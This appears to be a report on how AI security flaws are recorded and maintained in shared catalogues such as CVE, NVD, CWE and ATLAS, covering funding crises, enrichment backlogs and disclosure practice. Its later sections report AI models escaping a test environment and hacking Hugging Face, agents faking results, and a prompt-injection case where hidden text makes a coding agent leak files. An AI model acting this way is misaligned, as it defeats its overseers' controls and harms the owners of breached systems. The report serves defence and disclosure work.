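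A security benchmark makes a system look safer than it is when its test for a successful attack is too strict. Suppose a prompt injection test counts an attack as successful only if the agent sends a password to one particular address. An agent that posts the password on a public page instead would pass. Authors can reduce this risk by having people read a sample of the results marked safe as well as the failures.

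A security benchmark also needs new attacks more urgently than a programming benchmark needs new bugs, because attackers change their methods. A developer can train a model to refuse anything that looks like a known jailbreak, and its score will rise even if a new jailbreak works as well as before. CAISI's results with AgentDojo show how misleading an old set of attacks can be. But each addition makes scores harder to compare over time. One solution is to run both the old and new versions of the benchmark on the same models for one release.

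Keeping test data hidden helps guard against leaks. In May 2026 CAISI found that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was competitive on the benchmarks its developer had reported but did worse on a held-out set, according to the *2026 May "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026). NIST has since started a programme that tests models on data they haven't seen, beginning with models that handle images and text, as described in PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

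Even a well-maintained benchmark eventually has to be retired, and its owner should clearly mark it as retired. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness*, a ranking based on 1,000 human-written hostile prompts, is labeled "Deprecated (as of January 2025)" at the top of its page. A benchmark that exists only as a paper and a set of files often has nobody to add such a label, so people may keep quoting its scores for years.

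## Keeping shared records accurate and funded

Retiring an old benchmark is one of many jobs that remain after publication. Suppliers dispute records, products change names, and two people unknowingly report the same flaw. Paid staff or volunteers have to handle these problems, and both are short of time because AI tools find flaws in large numbers.

### What happens to a record after acceptance

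| Job | What it involves | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting | Changing a description, version range or reference | The product name in GitLab's record doesn't specify the Enterprise Edition |
| Merging or splitting | Keeping one identifier for duplicates, or giving separate flaws their own | Two people report the same prompt injection in an agent |
| Deprecating | Retiring an entry but keeping its number | MITRE replaces a CWE entry whose meaning has to change |
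| Remapping | Moving a record to a better weakness type | Mattermost used CWE-1426 for what looks like missing authorization |
| Answering disputes | Considering a supplier's objection and recording it | A supplier calls the reported behaviour normal for a language model |

Keeping a CVE record accurate is mostly the job of the CNA that published it, and many records have gaps. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) found that fewer than half of CVE records name the person who discovered the flaw. By adding suppliers' advisories, bug bounty credits and other public sources, Mosk could identify a finder for 73% of records.

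A correction to a CVE record also has to reach copies of that record. The best known are in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs. NVD analysts used to review every record that changed after they had worked on it. Since April 2026, they have reviewed a changed record only if they know of a change that materially affects the information they added. Anyone who gets a CVE record corrected should therefore check the NVD's version too.

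Remapping is hard to automate. At the CVE Program's July forum, Obinna Okeke of Bowling Green State University presented research on how well language models choose a CWE entry for vulnerable code. According to the CVE Program's summary of the talk, the models were better at recognising that code was vulnerable than at naming the exact weakness, and sometimes picked the right family of weaknesses but the wrong entry within it. Okeke checked the models' answers against existing records and acknowledged that some of those records may be wrong.

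### Who pays for the upkeep

| Project | Main source of money | Who does most of the work |
|---|---|---|
| CVE | CISA pays MITRE; each CNA bears its own costs | CNAs and MITRE's staff |
| NVD | NIST, with CISA's help until 2024 | Contractors |
| CWE | CISA pays MITRE | MITRE's staff, with volunteers in working groups |
| ATLAS | MITRE and member companies of its research centre | MITRE's staff |
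| OWASP guides | Sponsors, donations and membership fees | Volunteers, some on their employers' time |
| ISO/IEC standards | Sales of standards and national bodies' fees | Experts whose employers pay for their time |
| MLCommons benchmarks | Member companies | Staff and working groups |

Volunteers make a project cheap to run, but their employers can move them to other work without notice. A government contract pays for regular staff but can lapse, as the NVD's did in 2024 and CVE's almost did in 2025.

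### The CVE funding crisis of April 2025

MITRE runs the CVE Program under a contract with CISA, and in April 2025 it warned that the contract was about to expire. According to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025), the CVE website would stay up, but MITRE would add no new records after 16 April. Yosry Barsoum, a MITRE vice president, expected harm to national databases, security tools, incident response and critical infrastructure.

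At the last minute, CISA used an option in its $57.8 million contract with MITRE to extend it until 16 March 2026, according to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE*.

CISA later disputed that money had been the problem. Hartman, then a senior CISA official, called it a "contract administration issue" that CISA had resolved before the contract lapsed. The unused option lends this some support. However, Barsoum thanked CISA for "identified incremental funding", which suggests that somebody did have to find money. Either way, a late decision by a single agency nearly stopped the assignment of new records.

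Several organisations then planned for a future without CISA. Longtime participants launched the CVE Foundation, a non-profit meant to secure the programme's independence, Government Technology reported. The European Union launched its own vulnerability database, and private firms reserved blocks of CVE numbers, according to daily.dev's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis*.

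CISA wants to keep its leading role and has argued that private organisations have conflicts of interest and put shareholder value ahead of national security. That is a fair objection to handing the list to a software supplier, but it doesn't apply to a non-profit foundation, which has no shareholders. The critics' best argument, which IT Pro attributes to many experts, is that the programme is a single point of failure. A second funder would have made the events of April 2025 much less alarming.

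Funding for the CVE programme now looks safer. CISA and MITRE renegotiated the contract, and the programme appears to have moved from discretionary spending to a protected line in CISA's budget, according to unnamed sources in *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (Brumfield, 2026). A copy of the report on longform.social quotes minutes from 21 January 2026, when the CVE Board heard that there would be "no funding cliff in March". CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called the programme "fully funded".

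The terms of the contract remain secret, apparently even from some Board members, so outsiders can't tell when it ends or what would happen if CISA's budget shrank.

### The National Vulnerability Database stops analysing everything

A CVE record may lack a severity score, a weakness type or product names that a scanner can match. For years the NVD's analysts added these details to every record they could, a step called enrichment.

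The contract for the National Vulnerability Database's analysts lapsed in February 2024. The Commerce Department's inspector general found that NIST had two years' notice but went without adequate staff until late November (Help Net Security, *How NIST fumbled management of the National Vulnerability Database*, 2026). CISA also stopped contributing money that year. By the end of 2025, more than 27,000 vulnerabilities were waiting to be analyzed.

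Some of the work was unnecessary. Nearly 80% of records already had a severity score from the organisation that submitted them. CISA had also started its own enrichment programme in May 2024, and both agencies used the same contractor, often for the same tasks on the same vulnerabilities.

NVD analysts enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. But Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports 48,171 new CVEs for that year, over 6,000 more than the analysts enriched.

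On 15 April 2026, NIST (2026) gave up trying to enrich everything. NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* lists three priority groups:

- flaws in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which NIST aims to enrich within one business day of their addition
- flaws in software that the US federal government uses
- flaws in "critical software", as a 2021 executive order defines it

NIST still lists all other CVEs but labels them "Lowest Priority - not scheduled for immediate enrichment". It also moved its pre-March 2026 backlog into an unscheduled category and stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the CNA had already supplied one.

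### What this means for a flaw in an AI library

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a free library that developers use to connect language models to other programs. There are no known attacks that use the flaw, and the library also falls outside the other two groups.

| Information | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Listing in the NVD | Usually within an hour of publication | The same |
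| Severity score | NIST added one, even if the CNA had too | Only the CNA's, if it gave one |
| Weakness type | NIST added one | Only the CNA's, if it gave one |
| Product name for scanners | NIST added one | Only the CNA's, if it gave one |

CISA may still add some data, as it did for the GitLab flaw. Otherwise the record contains only what the CNA supplied. A company whose scanner relies on the NVD's product names could use the library for months without an alert. If attackers exploit the flaw and CISA adds it to its catalogue, NIST should fill the gaps within a day, but that would be too late for the first victims.

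The researcher can ask the CNA for a complete record before publication, with a score, a CWE label, exact versions and the package's standard name. The researcher can also email NIST to request enrichment. NIST reviews such requests but promises only to schedule the work "as resources allow".

A requester could argue that the library is critical software. The categories listed in Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) include operating systems, web browsers and remote access tools, but not AI. A library counts only when software in one of those categories needs it to work. But the underlying definition also covers software designed to have direct or privileged access to networks or computing resources. An agent that runs commands on a server seems to fit that description, though it is unclear whether NIST would agree.

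Dropping duplicate severity scores was sensible. The missing product names are a bigger loss because few readers can replace them. Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat told the July forum that inconsistent and incomplete identifiers already cause false alarms and a lot of manual checking. Starks (2026) reported in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* that experts criticised CISA's September plan for better CVE data because it didn't address software identifiers. NIST asked the public in August for ideas on modernising the database, according to Poireault (2026) in *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*.

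### More records and many more reports

Forecasts of new CVEs for 2026 went out of date within months. In April, Infosecurity Magazine quoted analyst Jerry Gamblin's forecast of 70,135 for the year, 46% above 2025. By September, the projection was about 96,000, SC Media reported. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the count passed 100,000 in November.

Mosk's data show when the rise came. They contain about 103,900 vulnerabilities for the 27 months to March 2026 and 73,200 for the seven months from April to October. The monthly average therefore went from about 3,850 to about 10,500. (These totals include 720 entries from China's national database that have no CVE number, too few to matter here.)

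The number of CNAs has grown much more slowly. There were over 400 in 2024, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA* (2025), more than 460 in September 2025, according to CISA (2025), and more than 530 by the following summer. In the last of those years, the number of CNAs grew by about 15% while the number of new records more than doubled, so the average CNA now has far more to publish.

The CVE Program held a forum on this load on 30 July 2026, and more than 700 people from 70 countries registered. Some said they were receiving at least ten times as many reports as before. They complained about duplicates, false positives and bugs with no effect on security. Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA described AI-written reports with fabricated evidence, and Jessy Ayala of the University of California, Irvine, described some that cited files that were not in the project.

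A polished but mistaken report may take a maintainer hours to check. Volunteers who maintain open-source software tended to say that automation had saved them little work, though researchers were more positive. Many participants found AI useful for drafting records and reproducing flaws.

This evidence is limited because people with a problem are more likely to attend a forum about it, and the organisers treated the poll as a trial run. Still, participants broadly agreed that checking reports had become the bottleneck. Ayala's team is developing a tool called MINT that checks whether the files named in a report exist and then summarises the report for a maintainer, who makes the decision.

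### Whether a growing catalogue means growing danger

Gamblin, by then at the security firm Empirical Security, told the forum that the "vulnpocalypse" was cancelled. CVE exists to give flaws names, so a longer list may only mean that people are finding and documenting more existing flaws. He pointed out that more organisations now report flaws and that only a small fraction of CVEs ever need urgent action. He argued that words such as "tsunami" push managers into unproductive responses, and that exploitation and repairs are better measures of risk than the size of the list.

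He is largely right about danger. A flaw doesn't become more harmful when it gets a number, and users are usually better off knowing about it. Two other speakers, Robert Hansen and Ray Carney, similarly said that disclosures are growing much faster than the number of flaws attackers use.

But the cost of maintaining the list depends on how many reports arrive, including those that never become CVE records, because somebody has to read a false report before rejecting it. The list can therefore become harder to maintain even if the software it describes is getting safer. Broader participation explains only part of the growth, because the number of CNAs has risen slowly.

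### What the Project Glasswing study measured

Mosk tested whether more disclosure leads to more attacks. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected American organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model much better at finding software flaws than any public one. The 12 launch partners included Microsoft, Google and Anthropic itself, and IBM joined in May. Anthropic's terms exclude Chinese-controlled firms, so Mosk used 267 Chinese firms as the main comparison group.

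Mosk counted each firm's published vulnerabilities, N, for every month from October 2025 to September 2026 and took log(1 + N). The logarithm makes proportional growth comparable across firms of very different sizes, and adding 1 keeps months with no vulnerabilities in the data. The effect is the average change at the Glasswing firms after they got access, minus the change at the comparison firms over the same period. An estimate of 0.784 means growth by a factor of e^0.784, or about 2.19, relative to the comparison firms.

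| Comparison | End of period | Estimate | Extra growth at Glasswing firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms | September 2026 | 0.784 | 119% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms | May 2026 | 0.339 | 40% |
| Chinese firms, with a pretend launch in April 2025 | September 2025 | −0.034 | None detectable |

The main estimate amounts to about 36 extra disclosures a month at each Glasswing firm, compared with an earlier average of 29 a month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose even more, by about 150%, so trivial flaws don't explain the increase.

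The smaller effect in the second row looks like a serious weakness, and it is only marginally significant on the main test. Timing probably explains part of this. Mosk had to stop that comparison in May because some of the 26 firms may have gained access in June, and the effect against Chinese firms was also smaller in the first two months than later.

Attackers didn't exploit a larger number of the Glasswing firms' flaws. The share exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4%, relative to Chinese firms. That share falls whenever the total number of flaws doubles and the number exploited stays the same, so the unchanged number is more informative. It supports Gamblin's argument, at least for large companies with good security teams.

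Two other findings matter more to people who maintain shared records. Outside researchers who had specialised in the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other suppliers' products, so smaller suppliers may be getting extra reports without having had access to the model. Most of the flaws may also not have been disclosed yet. Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones within a month, but the extra disclosures came to only about 470 a month.

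Mosk found no sign that suppliers had become slower at fixing flaws, but could measure only flaws that suppliers had both fixed and disclosed. The study can't show whether users installed the fixes, and it doesn't measure how many of the new records contain errors. Anthropic chose the 13 firms, which are much larger than most of the Chinese ones. China also has its own disclosure rules. Mosk looked for changes in how those rules worked around the time of the launch and found none.

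### Signs of a maintained knowledge base

A reader can check most of these signs in a few minutes.

| Sign | What to look for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the last release | A recent version with a list of changes | Bulk imports can make a neglected project look busy |
| Open submissions | A working form or public queue, with decisions on older proposals | A short queue may mean that proposals arrive by another route, as they seem to at ATLAS |
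| Named editors | People or a team with a contact address | The names may be years old |
| Deprecation policy | A rule for retiring entries, and retired entries that readers can still find | A policy is no use if nobody applies it |
| Stable identifiers | An old number that still leads to the entry or its replacement | The number may stay the same while the meaning changes |

The signs work best together. AVID has published hundreds of new reports this year but has stopped naming recurring failures, so judging it by its release date alone would be too favourable. CWE does well on most of the signs. It released version 5.0 in October and keeps old numbers meaningful, though it was slow to update its advice on CWE-1426 to reflect a newer entry.

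A more demanding test is to find an entry with a known mistake and check how long it took to correct, though few projects publish such figures. In IT Pro's *How CISA plans to shake up the CVE program*, Ronald Lewis of the security firm Black Duck is quoted asking what error rate CISA would accept in CVE records, how quickly CNAs should respond and how complete a record should be. CISA's framework proposes things to measure, but Lewis found its definitions of success too vague to show whether the programme is improving.

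In April 2025, CVE's contract was days from expiring, and none of the five signs would have shown it. CVE was still publishing new records every day, and its identifiers were stable. Anyone who builds a product on a knowledge base should also find out who funds it and until when, and keep a local copy if the licence allows.

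## Why many organisations publish instead, and how to do both

A well-run knowledge base still needs people to send it their findings, but many only publish them in a paper or blog post. Piao and colleagues drew on a collection of 359 papers on AI security and safety from four security conferences between 2020 and 2024. ATLAS had 33 case studies in September 2025. The comparison is rough, because many papers concern defences or refine a known attack. But if even a tenth of the papers had each led to a new case study, ATLAS would have had about twice as many case studies.

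Organisations seldom explain why they didn't submit their work to a standards body or knowledge base, so outsiders have to infer the reasons from the rules, the costs and a few well-documented cases. Some reasons explain only why organisations publish before submitting, while others explain why they never submit at all.

### Speed

A blog post can go online within days. The table gives one case for each route, except that the July attack on Hugging Face appears three times. These are single cases and the periods start at different points, so the comparison is only rough.

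| Route | Case | Period measured | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blog post | Hugging Face's first account of the attack | End of the attack to publication | 3 days |
| Detailed report | OpenAI's account of the same attack | End of the attack to publication | 44 days |
| Incident database | The AI Incident Database's entry on it | Hugging Face's post to the entry | At most 8 days |
| CVE record | The flaw in GitLab's AI agent | Reservation of the number to publication | 19 days |
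| CWE entry | CWE-1427, prompt injection | The last submission to release | 151 days |
| ATLAS case study | ShadowRay, an attack on software for running AI workloads | Repair of the first flaws to the case study | About 9 months or more |
| Formal standard | ISO/IEC 27090 | Start of work to publication | About 4 years |

The ShadowRay figure is approximate because the Center for Threat-Informed Defense dates the repairs only to "late 2023". It announced the case study on 30 September 2024. MITRE has since moved ATLAS to monthly releases, so a similar case would probably appear sooner now.

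Publishing first makes sense because it is faster, but a team can still send MITRE a proposal the next day and do other work while it waits for an answer. The delay can do harm indirectly, because the person who found the flaw may have changed jobs by the time an editor has questions.

### Credit and marketing

Researchers build careers on papers and citations, but shared records credit them less reliably. Mosk found that many CVE records don't name the person who discovered the vulnerability, and contributors to MLCommons' list of jailbreaks have nothing to cite because the list is secret.

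The OWASP AI Exchange gives contributors better credit. It names them and usually describes what they added, such as a "staged commit" for irreversible agent actions. But someone who adopts that measure will probably cite the Exchange rather than the person who wrote it.

Credit therefore helps explain why people stop after publishing a paper. They already have most of the recognition they will get, and submitting the work to a shared standard or knowledge base takes more hours for very little extra.

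Marketing can encourage contributions to shared records. Trend Micro, a security company, submitted a case study to ATLAS about an attacker who tampers with an AI model through the cloud registry that stores it. In related research, the company had found more than 8,000 such registries exposed to the internet, 70% of which let outsiders add files. In its announcement, Trend Micro called the case study a "major milestone", noted that MITRE had accepted only 31 since 2020, and promoted its own security platform.

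An ATLAS number is useful publicity because a company can't award one to itself. Its publicity value may fade as the catalogue grows, and not every shared record offers the same benefit. The OWASP AI Exchange tells contributors not to promote commercial tools or companies, and readers of an ISO standard can't see which company's engineer wrote a clause. A company that mainly wants publicity therefore has little reason to work on the Exchange or an ISO standard.

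### Cost and control

CVE, CWE, ATLAS and the incident databases charge nothing for a submission, so the burden is mostly staff time. Formal standards can take a lot of it. An expert who spends four hours a month on a project would spend 144 hours over the 36 months that ISO and IEC now allow before the approval stage. That is manageable for a large supplier but probably not for a start-up with five employees, especially if meetings involve travel.

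Contributors also lose control of their text. MITRE's staff can rewrite a CWE proposal or use only part of it. An organisation can publish what it likes on its own website and change it at any time. OpenAI (2026), for example, published its first post on the Hugging Face attack on 21 July and added updates on 29 July and 26 August.

For most finders this is a weak reason not to submit, because MITRE's licence lets them keep publishing their own version. It matters more to a company describing its own failure, since an outside editor may add accounts that the company would have left out.

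### Confidentiality and legal risk

Confidentiality may explain why so many published accounts are vague, since a company can describe an attack in general terms and keep back the details that an editor would need. It doesn't explain why someone publishes and then submits nothing, because a company that can't reveal an attack can't publish it either.

Private sharing is an alternative. Anyone can report an incident to MITRE, which passes protected and anonymised data to a group of trusted contributors. The group may learn from the report, but the public gets no record of it.

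Legal risk also mostly discourages researchers from disclosing flaws at all. Researchers take the main risks when they test someone else's product and when they publish the results. Piao and colleagues cite earlier work in which academics who reported flaws met with inconsistent procedures and even hostility. A later submission to CWE or ATLAS adds little to that risk, because the facts are already public.

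Telling the supplier first also carries a risk, because the supplier learns the finder's name and could threaten legal action before anything is public. A finder worried about this can report anonymously through the coordination centre CERT/CC.

### Nowhere to send it, and no reply

Some findings have no obvious place in the public knowledge bases. CVE usually doesn't accept jailbreaks, AVID has stopped naming recurring failures, and CWE entries require the underlying mistake, which the finder may not know. If a jailbreak works on six companies' models, a blog post may be the only place to describe it properly.

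Others know where to send a report but get no answer. According to Piao and colleagues, Boucher and colleagues reported that a single invisible change to a text could mislead several companies' language software. They received little response, and most of the suppliers did not fix the problem at the time. Studies also repeatedly find that people who look for flaws complain about slow replies, arguments over severity and poor feedback.

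This evidence concerns suppliers, so it supports the point about catalogues only indirectly. MITRE warns that it may not answer every proposal for ATT&CK. It was more encouraging about ATLAS in March 2022, when it told contributors that its team would review each case study and send feedback.

People probably stop after publishing mainly because they lack a suitable body to submit to, fear getting no reply, and receive little credit. Catalogues can do the most about the lack of replies. A promise to answer within 30 days, even with a refusal, might bring in more submissions than another improvement to the web form.

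### Why editors want a publication first

Work often has to be published before it can enter a shared record. The CVE Program requires a public page about the flaw, and MITRE wants references for its catalogues. Editors also work from accounts that other people have published, as MITRE did in the OpenClaw investigation Sundar describes.

An editor can turn a publication into a case study in an afternoon if it has a public link and gives a step-by-step account with product versions. If the author writes only that an agent "was manipulated", the editor has to ask what happened or guess.

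### What happened to the Hugging Face reports

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks with reduced safeguards. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible.

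Two reports followed on 26 August. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes the main technical events and a plan that includes tighter network controls, monitoring of the models' written reasoning and a more centralised incident response. The other came from METR, which studies the abilities and behaviour of AI agents, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The reports are 37 and 91 pages long, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

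OpenAI asked for the outside investigation and limited the dates it could cover. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. Fortune reports that they could examine only 7 to 13 July, but Redwood Research's web version of the report (2026) gives the period as 26 June to 13 July.

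Together, the two reports contain far more detail than a typical entry in a shared knowledge base. Several knowledge bases have recorded the incident, but none appears to have made full use of the reports.

| Knowledge base | What it has on the incident |
|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | One entry, number 1604, with 12 linked reports |
| OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | At least six separate entries |
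| OWASP AI Exchange | An example in its section on isolating agents |
| ATLAS | Nothing in the July 2026 release, which predates the attack; later releases may include it |
| ATT&CK | No mention in MITRE's summary of the October release, though the full list of campaigns may include it |

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* (2026) is the most useful of these entries. The database recorded the event quickly, and the Japanese version, *インシデント 1604* (2026), was online by 24 July. Its editor has since added a dated timeline. The entry also links to a news story about employees who had warned OpenAI about security, which the company would be unlikely to feature prominently in its own post.

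But neither August report appears by title among the 12 links, although the timeline runs to 25 September. A reader who relies on the entry could miss the two most detailed accounts of the attack. Anyone could submit the missing links in a few minutes.

The OECD's monitor has the opposite problem. It collects news stories automatically and has produced several entries for the same attack:

- On 20 July, OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) described an unnamed agent.
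- On 21 July, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) classified the harm as disruption of critical infrastructure.
- On 25 July, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) attributed the attack to a single agent.
- On 28 July, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) attributed it to two models.
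- The same day, OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026) went back to one agent and added a second victim.
- On 6 August, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* (2026) described agents communicating through a shared package repository.

A later technical reconstruction, which the AI Incident Database links to, refers to a swarm of 700 agents. Someone counting incidents in the OECD's monitor could count this one six times, and the number of agents varies between sources from one or two to 700. A human editor could have merged the monitor's entries in an hour, though the monitor does label its text as AI-generated and warn that it doesn't represent the OECD's official views.

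The contribution to the OWASP AI Exchange is smaller but may help developers more. Zachary Satterly added the incident as an example and wrote up a control called "allowed-service isolation". Developers who have never used OpenAI's test systems can decide whether they need the control, whereas incident entries and a company's plan for its own systems aren't written for them.

The Hugging Face attack doesn't fit ATLAS's definitions neatly. In the July data, MITRE defines each tactic by what an "adversary" is trying to do, and defines initial access as trying to get into an AI system. In this attack, the AI system was the attacker, and nobody had told it to attack the company. MITRE could record the incident under its existing techniques, but an editor would first have to decide who the adversary was.

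Part of the incident would fit CVE without such difficulty, because a software flaw can get an identifier in the usual way. The security firm Rescana reports that the maker of Artifactory, a product for storing software packages, was told of a previously unknown flaw in it. Rescana found no official ATT&CK technique numbers in the accounts it reviewed from Hugging Face, OpenAI and METR, so anyone who wants to add the attack to a catalogue has to match its steps to techniques first.

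### What is lost when nobody follows up

Without an identifier, people can't easily tell whether two accounts describe the same event. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR wants AI companies to track such cases systematically. If each company kept its own list with its own numbers, combining the lists would count some cases twice.

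A missing identifier for a product flaw also affects users directly. The prompt injection flaw in Context7 was public for more than five months before it had a CVE record. During that time, a scanner that relied on CVE numbers couldn't have warned anyone about it.

A blog post also depends on its author to keep it up to date. OpenAI has linked its first post to its later findings, which is good practice, but many authors never return to an old post. Formal standards are slow to appear, and ISO27001security criticised the delay to ISO/IEC 27090, but it also acknowledged that ISO keeps improving its standards after publication.

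### When publishing alone is right

Some findings don't belong in a shared record. An attack that worked twice in 50 attempts on one model may be worth a short post so that other people can try it. Submitting it as a new technique would take up an editor's time before anyone knows whether it is real, and maintainers already receive more reports than they can check.

An early entry can also entrench a bad category, as may have happened with CWE-1426, which MITRE discourages people from using. When specialists disagree about what a category means, a paper that explains both positions may be more useful than another entry, which would have to be based on one of them.

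Some findings will be obsolete before an editor reads them. If a jailbreak depends on wording specific to one hosted model and the supplier replaces that model a month later, users have nothing to update and developers can learn little from the jailbreak. Such a finding would be especially unsuitable for a formal standard.

These exceptions are easy to abuse, because authors can call almost any result preliminary. A sensible rule is to review the finding after six months. If other people have reproduced it, or it works on a second product, the author should send it to a catalogue.

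### A plan for a small team

Suppose three researchers are testing a coding agent that people install on their own computers. They find that text hidden in a bug report can make the agent send private files to an outside address. They know of no real attacks. The plan below lists the steps from the discovery to entries in the shared records. The hours are rough estimates for the whole team, and the 90-day embargo is only an example.

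| When | What the team does | Estimated hours |
|---|---|---|
| Before contacting anyone | Repeats the attack on the latest version, counts the successes and searches the CVE list for duplicates | 8–16 |
| Day 1 | Sends the supplier a private report, a request for a CVE identifier and a proposed publication date | 3–5 |
| Days 2 to 89 | Answers questions, tests the repair and agrees on the final date | 4–10 |
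| Day 90 | Publishes a write-up that gives the CVE identifier | 10–20 |
| Days 91 to 93 | Checks the CVE record and asks for corrections | 1–2 |
| The next two weeks | Submits a case study to ATLAS | 4–8 |
| The next month | Proposes a control to the OWASP AI Exchange | 2–4 |
| The same month | Suggests an improvement to CWE-1427, if the case adds anything | 1–2 |
| Six months later | Checks every entry and link | 1 |

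The work up to and including publication takes 25 to 51 hours, and a careful team would do most of it anyway. The work afterwards takes another 9 to 17 hours, about a third as much.

The first report should fit on a page and include the exact hidden text and the success rate, for example 14 out of 20 attempts. In the same message, the team should ask the supplier for a CVE identifier. If the supplier isn't a CNA, the team should ask a research CNA instead.

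The team may struggle to find a contact, since more than a third of the AI vendors in Piao and colleagues' study had no reporting channel. If no one answers within a week, the team should try another contact. After two weeks, it could ask CERT/CC to help.

The supplier may reply that language models simply behave this way. The team can then point out that the supplier lets the agent send files to a new address without asking the user, and can change that. If the supplier still refuses an identifier, the team can publish once the embargo ends and take the refusal to the responsible Root, which triggers the 72-hour procedure.

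The team should write its public account during the embargo, for editors who may use it later. The account should list the steps of the attack in order, with an ATLAS identifier for each, and name CWE-1427 as the weakness if it matches the cause. It should also give the affected and fixed versions and say that anyone may reuse the text.

Organisations can delay publishing ready-to-use attack code until users have had time to update. ATLAS lists searching for published analyses of AI vulnerabilities as a separate attacker technique, and its description includes looking for existing attack code. MITRE rates the technique as "Demonstrated", one level below use in a known real attack.

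The team can take most of the ATLAS case study directly from the write-up. It should state clearly that it ran an exercise and knows of no victims. It could also offer a harmless version of its test. Cunningham and Dotter report that MITRE's project has begun writing playbooks for re-enacting attacks on AI systems, and prompt injection against company chatbots was among the first scenarios.

For the OWASP AI Exchange, the team should turn the fix into general advice, such as requiring a user's approval before an agent sends files to an address it hasn't used before.

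The team shouldn't propose a new CWE weakness until it has found the same mistake in several agents. An AI Incident Database report can wait unless the team learns that someone was harmed or nearly harmed. Formal standards can wait too, though it's worth commenting on NIST's overlays for agents if a draft is open for comment.

If the team has only one working day left after publication, it should spend the first hour on the CVE record, because users need that record to find out whether they are affected. The team should spend the rest of the day on the ATLAS case study.
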